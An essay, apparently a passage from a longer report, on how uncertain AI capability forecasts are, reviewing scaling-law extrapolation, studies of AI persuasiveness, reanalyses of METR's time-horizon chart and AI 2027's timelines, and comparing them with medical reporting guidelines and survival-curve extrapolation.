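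In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues showed the effect with real training runs. They trained language models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters under many different settings, drew separate samples of 128 runs, and fitted a scaling law to each. The samples came from the same experiment, so they differed only by chance. The fitted laws agreed well near the data but diverged as the researchers extended them to larger scales.

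Most of the divergence came from uncertainty about the floor. Small models are far above it, so their results are weak evidence of where it is, and a slightly higher floor with a slightly steeper curve fits them about as well. At very large scales the rest of the formula shrinks towards zero, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimate of the floor.

This can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of arranging the layers in a language model. In their long-range forecasts, the design that was worse at the sizes they tested eventually overtook the other if each design had its own floor, but never did if both had the same floor. The data were not enough to determine which assumption was right.

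Their results also show that modest extrapolation can work. Laws fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model quite well, if the researchers had tuned the training settings thoroughly. The law was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each model size, but no scaling law was visible when they tried only 4 or 16. Poor tuning always makes a model look worse than it could be, so the error does not average out.

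None of these intervals covers the last source of error, the choice of curve. The prediction band, the bootstrap and the separate samples all assume that one formula is correct, but even curves from the same family can fit the data almost equally well and diverge widely beyond the data (see the previous section). A forecaster can fit several plausible curves and show a band for each, but cannot calculate the chance that all of them are wrong.

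### Measuring how persuasion grows with scale

Two studies of political persuasion show how to report many of these uncertainties for a risky capability. A model that could persuade people more effectively than any campaigner would be useful for propaganda, and researchers can measure its persuasiveness only by testing it on people.

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages on 10 US political issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a model's message, a human's message or nothing, then asked how much they agreed with the position the messages argued for. A model of average size in the sample, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 7.5). Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size added 1.26 points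 (0.65 to 1.87), or about 2.9 points (1.5 to 4.3) for a tenfold larger model.

The analysis separates several sources of variation that other charts merge. The persuasive effect varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between messages, 2.3 between issues and 1.0 between models, after allowing for model size. The slope also varied between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If that variation follows a bell curve, about a third of issues would have slopes below 0.4 or above 2.1. The researchers plotted a 95% prediction interval across issues alongside the average line to show how poorly the average might describe a new issue.

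The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus because nobody outside the companies knew the models' sizes. Repeating the analysis with values up to and beyond a trillion made little difference. A curve did not fit the data significantly better than a straight line.

In the follow-up study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used conversations instead of single messages. They recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

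To measure the effect of scale, the researchers compared 17 models whose training compute spanned four orders of magnitude. They reported separate slopes for open models they had given identical chat training and for models that companies had trained further in their own ways.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute (points) | 95% interval | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 | Yes |
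| Identical chat training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 | No |
| Companies' own training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 | No |

The researchers preregistered their analysis, which means they published their plan before they knew the results. The plan also included a test of the functional form. They left out one result at a time, fitted a straight line and a flexible curve to the rest, and checked which better predicted the missing result. The flexible curve did not predict significantly better, so they kept the line.

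They used the slope for all models to predict that a model with 100 times the compute of the then-current frontier models would gain 3.19 points over a baseline of 10.6. Doubling the ends of the slope's interval gives a range of 2.1 to 4.3 points. But the models closest to that forecast are the companies' own, and the slope for those models gives a range of −2.4 to 3.7 points, so the data for frontier models are compatible with no gain from scale.

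The scatter between models was as large as the predicted gain. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe used the same amount of compute, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. An interval for the slope does not include this scatter, so readers should not treat it as a forecast for the next model. The researchers rightly concluded from the comparison that further training aimed at particular skills could matter more than scale.

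Hackenburg and colleagues also disclose weaknesses in their evidence. Their volunteers were not a representative sample, but weighting them to match the British population gave essentially the same results. Several companies' compute figures are estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 is based on industry insiders' remarks that it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. They published their code and aggregated data, and withheld only the conversations, to protect participants' privacy.

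Those models are now old, and researchers have since begun to test some persuasion thresholds directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

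## METR's time-horizon chart reanalysed

The best-known capability scaling curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It plots leading models' 50% time horizons on software tasks against their release dates, and since 2023 the horizon has doubled roughly every four months. METR publishes its results and analysis code, so outsiders have repeated the analysis with different curves, definitions and human completion times. Their reanalyses show how much each choice affects the results on a single set of data.

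### How METR makes the chart

METR first recruits software engineers to attempt each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate for those. The shortest tasks take about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

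Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

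80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as three. It computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within families, then attempts at each task. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the record-setting models' horizons, and the slope gives the doubling time.

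The exponential trend is not built into this procedure. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons are calculated without release dates. A comment on *how to game the metr plot*, a critique of the chart, adds that many other curves relating success to task length also produce an exponential trend.

### The choice of tasks and starting year

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling time before and after the change.

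| Models included in the trend | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the trend since 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The new tasks shortened the doubling time for the trend since 2023 by a fifth. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

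The starting year matters even more. With the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, about five doublings short of a working month (167 hours). The trend since 2019 puts a working-month horizon 32 months away, compared with 22 months for the trend since 2023 and 15 months for the trend since 2024. Leaving out the older models therefore cuts the forecast time by about half.

METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval. This is weak reassurance, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two versions share most of their tasks.

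### How more successes can lower a horizon

Alexander Barry audited the curve fitting for METR in March 2026, just after METR had corrected a mistake in it. The program had penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation, which made every model's curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

To show how sensitive the fit was, Barry altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, by changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

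This is because a single value of β has to fit both short and long tasks. The table compares two curves whose slopes, 0.6 and 0.95, roughly reproduce the horizons in Barry's experiment.

| Task length | Shallow curve (h = 12 hours) | Steep curve (h = 9 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 62% | 62% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
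| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The steep curve predicts that the model will almost never fail a one-minute task. Real models occasionally do, perhaps through carelessness, and each such failure makes the steep curve fit much worse. The fitting program therefore produces the shallow curve, which predicts more failures on short tasks but also more successes on long ones. Without the short-task failures, it can produce the steep curve. Both curves give the same success rate at 5.5 hours, but the steep one falls to 50% at a shorter task length. There are few long tasks to correct the error, and none above 30 hours.

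The 80% horizon almost doubled in the experiment, to more than 2 hours, even though the 50% horizon fell. Readers who saw only one of these figures would think the model had either improved greatly or got worse, depending on which one they saw.

### The rest of the audit

Barry tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, some gave every model the same slope, and some assumed no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, he left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted them and predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian later found the same improvement on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy.

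About 15% of the tasks are public, so models might have seen the answers in training. Leaving these tasks out usually changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks, including one on which the success rate rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of this type. Barry therefore suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

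The task lengths are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping task lengths at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

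Barry also tried a method called SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the data, measures how the result changes, and extrapolates back to what it would be with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. He warned readers not to rely on the figure. When he added as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the effect ranged from nothing to a 150% increase.

These changes amount to modest delays, though they look large as percentages. If the horizon doubles every four months and the whole trend line moves down with the newest model, the delays are as follows.

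| Change | Effect on 50% horizon | Delay in reaching a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% lower | Up to 1.3 months |
| Using another plausible curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.5 months |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower | 0.6 to 0.9 months |
| Correcting for noisy lengths (Opus 4.6) | 36% lower | 2.6 months |
| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 2.9 months |

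The delays cannot be added up because the changes overlap. When Barry left out the public tasks and corrected for noise, Opus 4.6's horizon came to 5 hours 20 minutes, which corresponds to a delay of 4.7 months. Several corrections also lower the newest models' horizons more than the older ones', which would flatten the trend and delay distant thresholds further.

Barry concluded that reasonable analysis choices generally leave the estimates within METR's wide confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the analysis does. The audit is still useful because most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, which means the central estimate is probably too high. Readers could not infer this from an interval of a factor of two either way.

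### Four trends that fit the same data

Barry's audit examined each model's horizon, while a Bayesian reanalysis from February 2026, one of several that Nguyen and Fithian cite, examined the trend across models. It estimated the models' abilities with item response theory and compared four shapes for their growth over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic and a power law, which both curved upwards; and an S-curve, which levelled off.

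All four curves fitted the results up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, about equally well, with the same average squared error in predicting success to three decimal places. But the S-curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually did. The upward-curving trends reached a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding, in 2030 or 2031 on average, and the straight line reached it about 1.7 years later.

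METR replied that its data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would fit the earlier models badly. The reanalysis then added those models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none of them fitted the bend in the trend around 2024 well. Models released since then make an early levelling-off less likely, but they don't show which of the rising curves is right.

According to the reanalysis, the 80% horizon is also ambiguous. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than is typical for its length was as difficult for AI as a typical task 4.7 times longer. An 80% horizon could therefore mean the length at which a model passes a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it passes 80% of attempts on randomly chosen tasks of that length. For the newest model in that analysis,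 the first definition gave about 110 minutes and the second about 5, compared with METR's own figure of 42.

METR's researchers answered that their method is closer to the second definition and that the 5-minute figure was probably too low. They argued that the reanalysis had treated errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty, which made tasks of the same length look more varied than they are. A separate Bayesian model by one of METR's statisticians gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones. Both sides had reasonable methods, but their answers differed by more than a factor of ten, so a safety threshold defined by an 80% horizon would need to specify the method as well as the number.

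### Whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress

On METR's chart, an increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, which they fitted to results from 26 models. They required only that the curve never fall.

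Their curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 25-minute task was barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one. Once a model could do the shorter tasks in this range, it could do most of the longer ones too, so its horizon could grow tenfold with little gain in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian checked the new curve by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Both of their statistical models did better than the single-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincided, so recent horizons change little.

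The study also explains why METR's chart works as well as it does. Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each AI a general ability score based on all its results. After they rescaled these scores to match METR's units, the scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. METR's published points may therefore be a better measure of an AI's general ability on these tasks than of how long a task it can complete.

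Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they are concerned that nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond 30 hours. If it is flat there, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could rise quickly with little real progress, but if it is steep, the horizon could stall while models continue to improve.

### Human times and the definition of a horizon

METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when only one or two people completed the task. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these human completion times through to the final trend. The models' confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

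An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 2.3 still moves the forecast date by nearly five months.

Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that. Thomas Kwa, one of the chart's main authors, had already explained in January 2026 that METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. This choice is reasonable, but unlike most of the changes in Barry's audit, reversing it would make the horizons longer and forecast dates earlier.

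The slope would change if the errors differed between short and long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is about 7.5 doublings. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two but got the short ones right, one of those doublings would disappear, and the doubling time would lengthen by about 15%. ErnestScribbler identifies a similar bias that cannot be tested with the public data. If METR assigned its best engineers to the hardest tasks, those tasks would appear too short.

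Redefining the horizon can change the slope much more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. On METR's data, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Part of the faster pace comes from how the new horizon is defined. It is the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one, and both curves fall as tasks get longer. If the human curve is a fraction r as steep as the model's, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon produces 1/(1 − r) doublings of the crossing point. With r at 0.72, that is 3.6 doublings, which shortens a doubling time of 6.8 months to 1.9 months. When the two slopes are this similar, a small error in either has a large effect on the forecast.

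### Saturation and the November 2026 update

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours.

A forecaster who started from Opus 4.6 alone and assumed a doubling every four months would predict a 167-hour horizon in 15 months. Starting from the upper or lower end of the interval would change that to 5 or 20 months. The upper end, 66 hours, is more than twice as long as METR's longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve in a region with no data.

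Adding long tasks makes time-horizon estimates less uncertain. When METR doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or more in January, the upper limit on Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to build and to time, and measuring each new generation of models requires longer ones.

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

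If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon is about two doublings short of a working month. It would get there in a little over 7 months at the new pace, or in about 14 months at the old pace of one doubling every 7 months. METR's original extrapolation put that milestone in 2030. That forecast now looks at least two years too late, and most of the error came from assuming that the long-run doubling time would continue.

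The update also added open-ended tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Tasks that a program can mark are easier both for developers to train models on and for METR to include, so a chart built from them will tend to overstate progress on other work.

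Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap with figures from inside AI companies. He used the relationship between Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times.

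Naam's large figures are for an 80% horizon that he extrapolated and METR did not measure, and the choice of method matters most at the 80% level. A gap of this size between kinds of work is still plausible, since Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam's comparison is good evidence against applying METR's horizons directly to everyday research work, but weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving at the software tasks themselves.

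### AI 2027's forecast

*AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, used METR's trend in its forecast of superhuman AI. One version of its timelines model started from the current horizon and calculated when AI could do the work of the best programmers. The model gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

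If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10T. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

| Doublings to the threshold | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | 80 | 35 |
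| 40 | 160 | 39 |

The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected that this curve had little evidence behind it and largely determined the forecast. On the table's figures, starting with a thousandth of today's horizon (about ten doublings lower) would delay reaching a threshold ten doublings above today's by only nine months, provided the first doubling still took four months. A forecast that hardly depends on current ability depends mostly on the assumed acceleration. titotal also criticised a widely shared graph of the forecast for showing a single curve without error bars, when several other curves fitted METR's points.

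The authors accepted some of the criticisms and revised their work, but still expected growth to accelerate. Their main argument is that an AI able to do everything a person can would have no limit on its horizon, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than an exponential. Kwa considers this a good argument. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives another reason to expect acceleration. Teams usually divide very long projects into shorter pieces, so an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to manage much longer projects the same way.

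Neither argument shows when the acceleration will begin or how strong it will be. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the limit in the example would be 80 months instead of 40. The same team's later model has a similar setting, and Kwa notes that changing it can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is weak evidence of acceleration. It is shorter than the 131 days (about 4.3 months) that METR had found for the trend since 2023, but longer than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) for the trend since 2024, and METR had changed the tasks in between.

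The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, now expects rapid progress partly for reasons other than the earlier curve. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the flaws in the earlier curve do not show whether the new forecast is right.

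### The readings that survive

The reanalyses support the chart's main historical finding that time horizons have grown roughly exponentially on software tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking. That growth remains when analysts change the success curve or the human times. The pace depends on the years and tasks included, but nearly all estimates of the doubling time for the 50% horizon are between three and seven months.

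The figures for individual models are much less reliable. Kwa says he does not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because all the models are tested on the same tasks and so share many errors.

The chart also cannot show how much work a company could safely hand over to AI. A 12-hour horizon means the model fails half the tasks that take a person 12 hours, and some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's whole set had 228 tasks, whereas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

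The distance to the threshold matters most for forecasts. A threshold two doublings above the November 2026 horizon is 7 to 14 months away, whether the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, goes back to doubling every seven months, or takes 10% less time to double each time. Under the same three assumptions, a threshold ten doublings above it is 36, 70 and 23 months away, respectively.

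## Reporting standards in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt for decades with missing results, outcomes chosen late and curves extended far beyond the data. Their main remedy is the reporting guideline, a checklist of the information readers need to judge a study. A guideline covers what researchers disclose and leaves the study's design to them.

The best known reporting standard is CONSORT, first published in 1996 for randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a flow diagram. It opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

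In principle, a reporting guideline includes an item because studies that left the information out misled people. The CONSORT team gathered published criticisms and evidence on how trials become biased, asked 317 people to rate possible changes, and settled the list with 30 invited experts. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a companion paper, gives the reasons for each item. Votes still matter a good deal. For EPIFORGE, a guideline for epidemic forecasts, a panel scored each proposed item from 1 to 10, and the organisers automatically kept those that averaged at least 8. An item's inclusion therefore shows that experts thought it important, but doesn't measure the harm done by omitting it.

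### Missing participants and switched outcomes

Suppose a drug does nothing, and 50 of the 100 people in each group of a trial recover. If 30 of those who are still ill drop out of the drug group and are not counted, the drug appears to have a recovery rate of 71% (50 of 70), against 50% in the other group. An evaluator can raise an AI agent's pass rate in the same way by discarding the runs in which it crashed.

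In CONSORT's flow diagram, researchers report how many people they assigned to each group, how many received the treatment, how many they analysed, and why they lost or excluded the rest (item 22). They also define who is included in each analysis and explain how they handled missing data (item 21).

Researchers can also mislead by choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of a "significant" result on any one outcome, and a trial measures ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A paper that presents only that outcome will make the drug look effective.

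Under CONSORT's item 14, researchers state what they measured (such as blood pressure), how they expressed it (such as the change since the start), how they combined it across patients (such as the median), and when they measured it. Under item 10, they list important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not planned, and give reasons. Similarly, a developer reporting a time horizon would fix the tasks, the success rate, the number of attempts and the fitting method in advance. The developer could still switch from the 50% horizon to the 80% one, but would tell readers about the change.

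### Guidelines for predictions and estimates

Capability forecasts are predictions, so reporting guidelines for prediction models fit them better than guidelines for trials. TRIPOD+AI covers statistical and machine-learning models that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 731 studies of such models for COVID-19 in the first year of the pandemic, and cites many reviews that found key details missing from prediction studies.

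Several of TRIPOD+AI's 27 items apply almost unchanged to a capability curve. Researchers who follow them explain why they omitted any data, describe the functional form, and publish the full fitted model so that others can use it. They also report which measures they used to evaluate the model and how well it performed, with confidence intervals.

Calibration measures the agreement between predicted and actual outcomes. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated, for instance if 40 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. Similarly, a capability index can rank AI models correctly while the dates forecast from it are wrong by a year.

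Collins and colleagues avoid the word "validation" because some researchers use it to mean adjusting a model and others use it to mean the final test. They require separate data for the final test, and item 16 covers any differences between those data and the data used for fitting. For a capability curve, the important difference is time, so the newest models should be the ones held out for the final test.

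Among medical reporting standards, EPIFORGE is the closest in subject to capability forecasting. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) set out its 19 items in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. They cite an earlier review, which found that forecasts of the Zika epidemic varied in whether others could reproduce them and whether they included uncertainty.

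Pollett and colleagues distinguish forecasts of what will happen from projections of what would happen under stated conditions. AISI relies on a similar distinction when it cautions that its hacking curve is not a prediction, but a developer who uses the curve to schedule safeguards is treating it as a forecast.

These EPIFORGE items deal with problems that also affect capability curves:

- **Timing (items 4 and 16).** Forecasters state whether they made the forecast before the outcome or reconstructed it afterwards. A dated, numbered version of the results lets others check.
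- **Data preparation (item 7).** They describe transformations, filled-in values, and how they treated outliers and influential points.
- **Testing (item 10).** They report how many models they considered at each stage. Someone who tries 20 curves on held-out data and publishes the best has used those data to choose the curve, so its good score is no longer a fair test.
- **A simple rival (item 12).** They compare the forecast with a basic method, such as a seasonal average. For AI, the rival might be last year's pace continued, and a complicated curve that cannot beat it is probably not worth using.
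- **Distance ahead (item 13).** They justify how far ahead they forecast, ideally showing how accuracy falls with distance.

GATHER covers modelled estimates, such as the number of deaths from a disease in countries with poor records. Analysts combine patchy data from many sources, much as Epoch AI's index combines test scores even though few models have taken every test. Cokljat, Henderson and colleagues explain in *Reporting of health estimates prior to GATHER* (2017) that such estimates are sensitive to the available data, assumptions and statistical technique, and that users often cannot reproduce them.

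*Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016) lists 18 reporting items. According to *Global estimates of country health indicators*, analysts following the guidelines state their rules for including data, identify exclusions made outside those rules, make the inputs available and explain how to get the code. They also state which sources of uncertainty their intervals include and omit. The same disclosure would help readers of capability charts, because the error bars may cover only one or two sources of error.

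### Extending survival curves

The closest medical parallel to a capability forecast is the survival forecast used to decide which drugs to fund. A trial may follow cancer patients for three years, but the average gain in survival depends partly on how long the surviving patients live afterwards. Analysts therefore fit a curve to the observed survival data and extend it, often for decades. In England, NICE uses these forecasts to decide whether the health service should pay for a treatment. *Prevalence of Immature Survival Data for Anti-Cancer Drugs* (Gibbons and Latimer, 2024) reports that 41% of NICE's decisions on single cancer treatments between 2015 and 2017 relied on trials with too little follow-up.

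*NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14* (Latimer, 2011) reviewed 45 cancer appraisals completed by the end of 2009. Of the 32 that extended a fitted curve, 22 gave some justification for the choice of curve, often very brief, but none gave a full one. Many analysts had considered only one curve and checked only that it lay close to the data.

Some analysts had also chosen their data points in questionable ways. In two appraisals, they dropped the last part of the data because few patients remained and the results were noisy. In two others, they fitted the curve to one point per month, which gave extra weight to the few patients remaining at the end and made the curve follow that part of the data more closely. Latimer advises against both practices and recommends excluding points only when there is clear evidence that they are wrong.

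Latimer's document is advice to NICE rather than official policy. It recommends comparing at least six curves that differ in how the hazard can change over time. The hazard is the risk of death at each moment among those still alive.

| Curve | How the hazard can change |
|---|---|
| Exponential | Stays constant |
| Weibull | Rises throughout or falls throughout |
| Gompertz | Rises or falls throughout, at an exponential rate |
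| Log-logistic | Falls throughout, or rises and then falls |
| Log-normal | Rises and then falls |
| Generalised gamma | Can take several of these shapes, or fall and then rise |

The analyst first checks which shapes the trial data allow. For a Weibull curve, the share of patients surviving to time t is S = exp(−λt^γ). Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln S) = ln λ + γ ln t

If the data follow a Weibull curve, a plot of the left side against ln t is therefore a straight line. If the slope γ is 1, the simpler exponential curve is enough. Analysts can test other curves with similar plots, and they consider more flexible models if none gives a straight line.

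The next step is to compare the remaining curves using fit statistics. The two usual ones are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. A lower AIC or BIC is better. Both penalise extra parameters, because a more flexible curve can always follow the data more closely. With 200 observations, each extra parameter adds 2 points to AIC and 5.3 to BIC.

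These statistics measure only how well a curve fits the trial data, so Latimer also recommends outside evidence about the years beyond the trial, such as a longer trial, a disease registry, clinical experts or biology. If a registry shows that 10% of similar patients survive five years, a curve that predicts 0% or 40% is doubtful. In an appraisal of a drug for mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, US registry data showed a small group of long-term survivors, so the independent assessors rejected the exponential curve in favour of a Weibull.

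Finally, the analyst chooses a main curve, gives reasons, and repeats the whole cost calculation with every other plausible curve. In an appraisal of rituximab for lymphoma, the manufacturer's approach implied that 79% of the extra time before the disease worsened would become extra life. The assessors repeated the calculation assuming that none of it would. The drug still cost less than £20,000 per year of healthy life gained, and the committee could be more confident in its recommendation.

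### When the choice of curve changes the verdict

The answer is not always so robust. Suppose a new drug costs £50,000 more per patient than the standard treatment, on which patients live three years on average. The health service will pay up to £30,000 for each extra year of life. After three years, half the patients on the new drug are alive. Both an exponential survival curve, 2^(−t/3), and a log-logistic one, 1/(1 + (t/3)^1.3), fit the trial data.

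| | Exponential | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after 1 year | 79% | 81% |
| Alive after 2 years | 63% | 63% |
| Alive after 3 years | 50% | 50% |
| Alive after 10 years | 10% | 17% |
| Alive after 20 years | 1% | 8% |
| Average survival, up to 30 years | 4.3 years | 6.0 years |
| Cost per extra year of life | £38,000 | £17,000 |

During the trial, the two curves stay within about two percentage points of each other, while the margin of error with 300 patients is nearly six points at the end. Yet whether the health service would buy the drug depends on which curve it uses.

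The log-logistic curve has an implausible tail. It implies that about 4% of survivors die each year 30 years after the trial began, when patients who started at 60 would be 90. Roughly 15% of 90-year-olds in the general population die each year. But rejecting the tail does not settle the question, because even if every survivor died at the 20-year mark, the log-logistic curve would put the cost at about £21,000 per extra year, still within the limit. Ten-year survival data would help, but nobody has them for a new drug.

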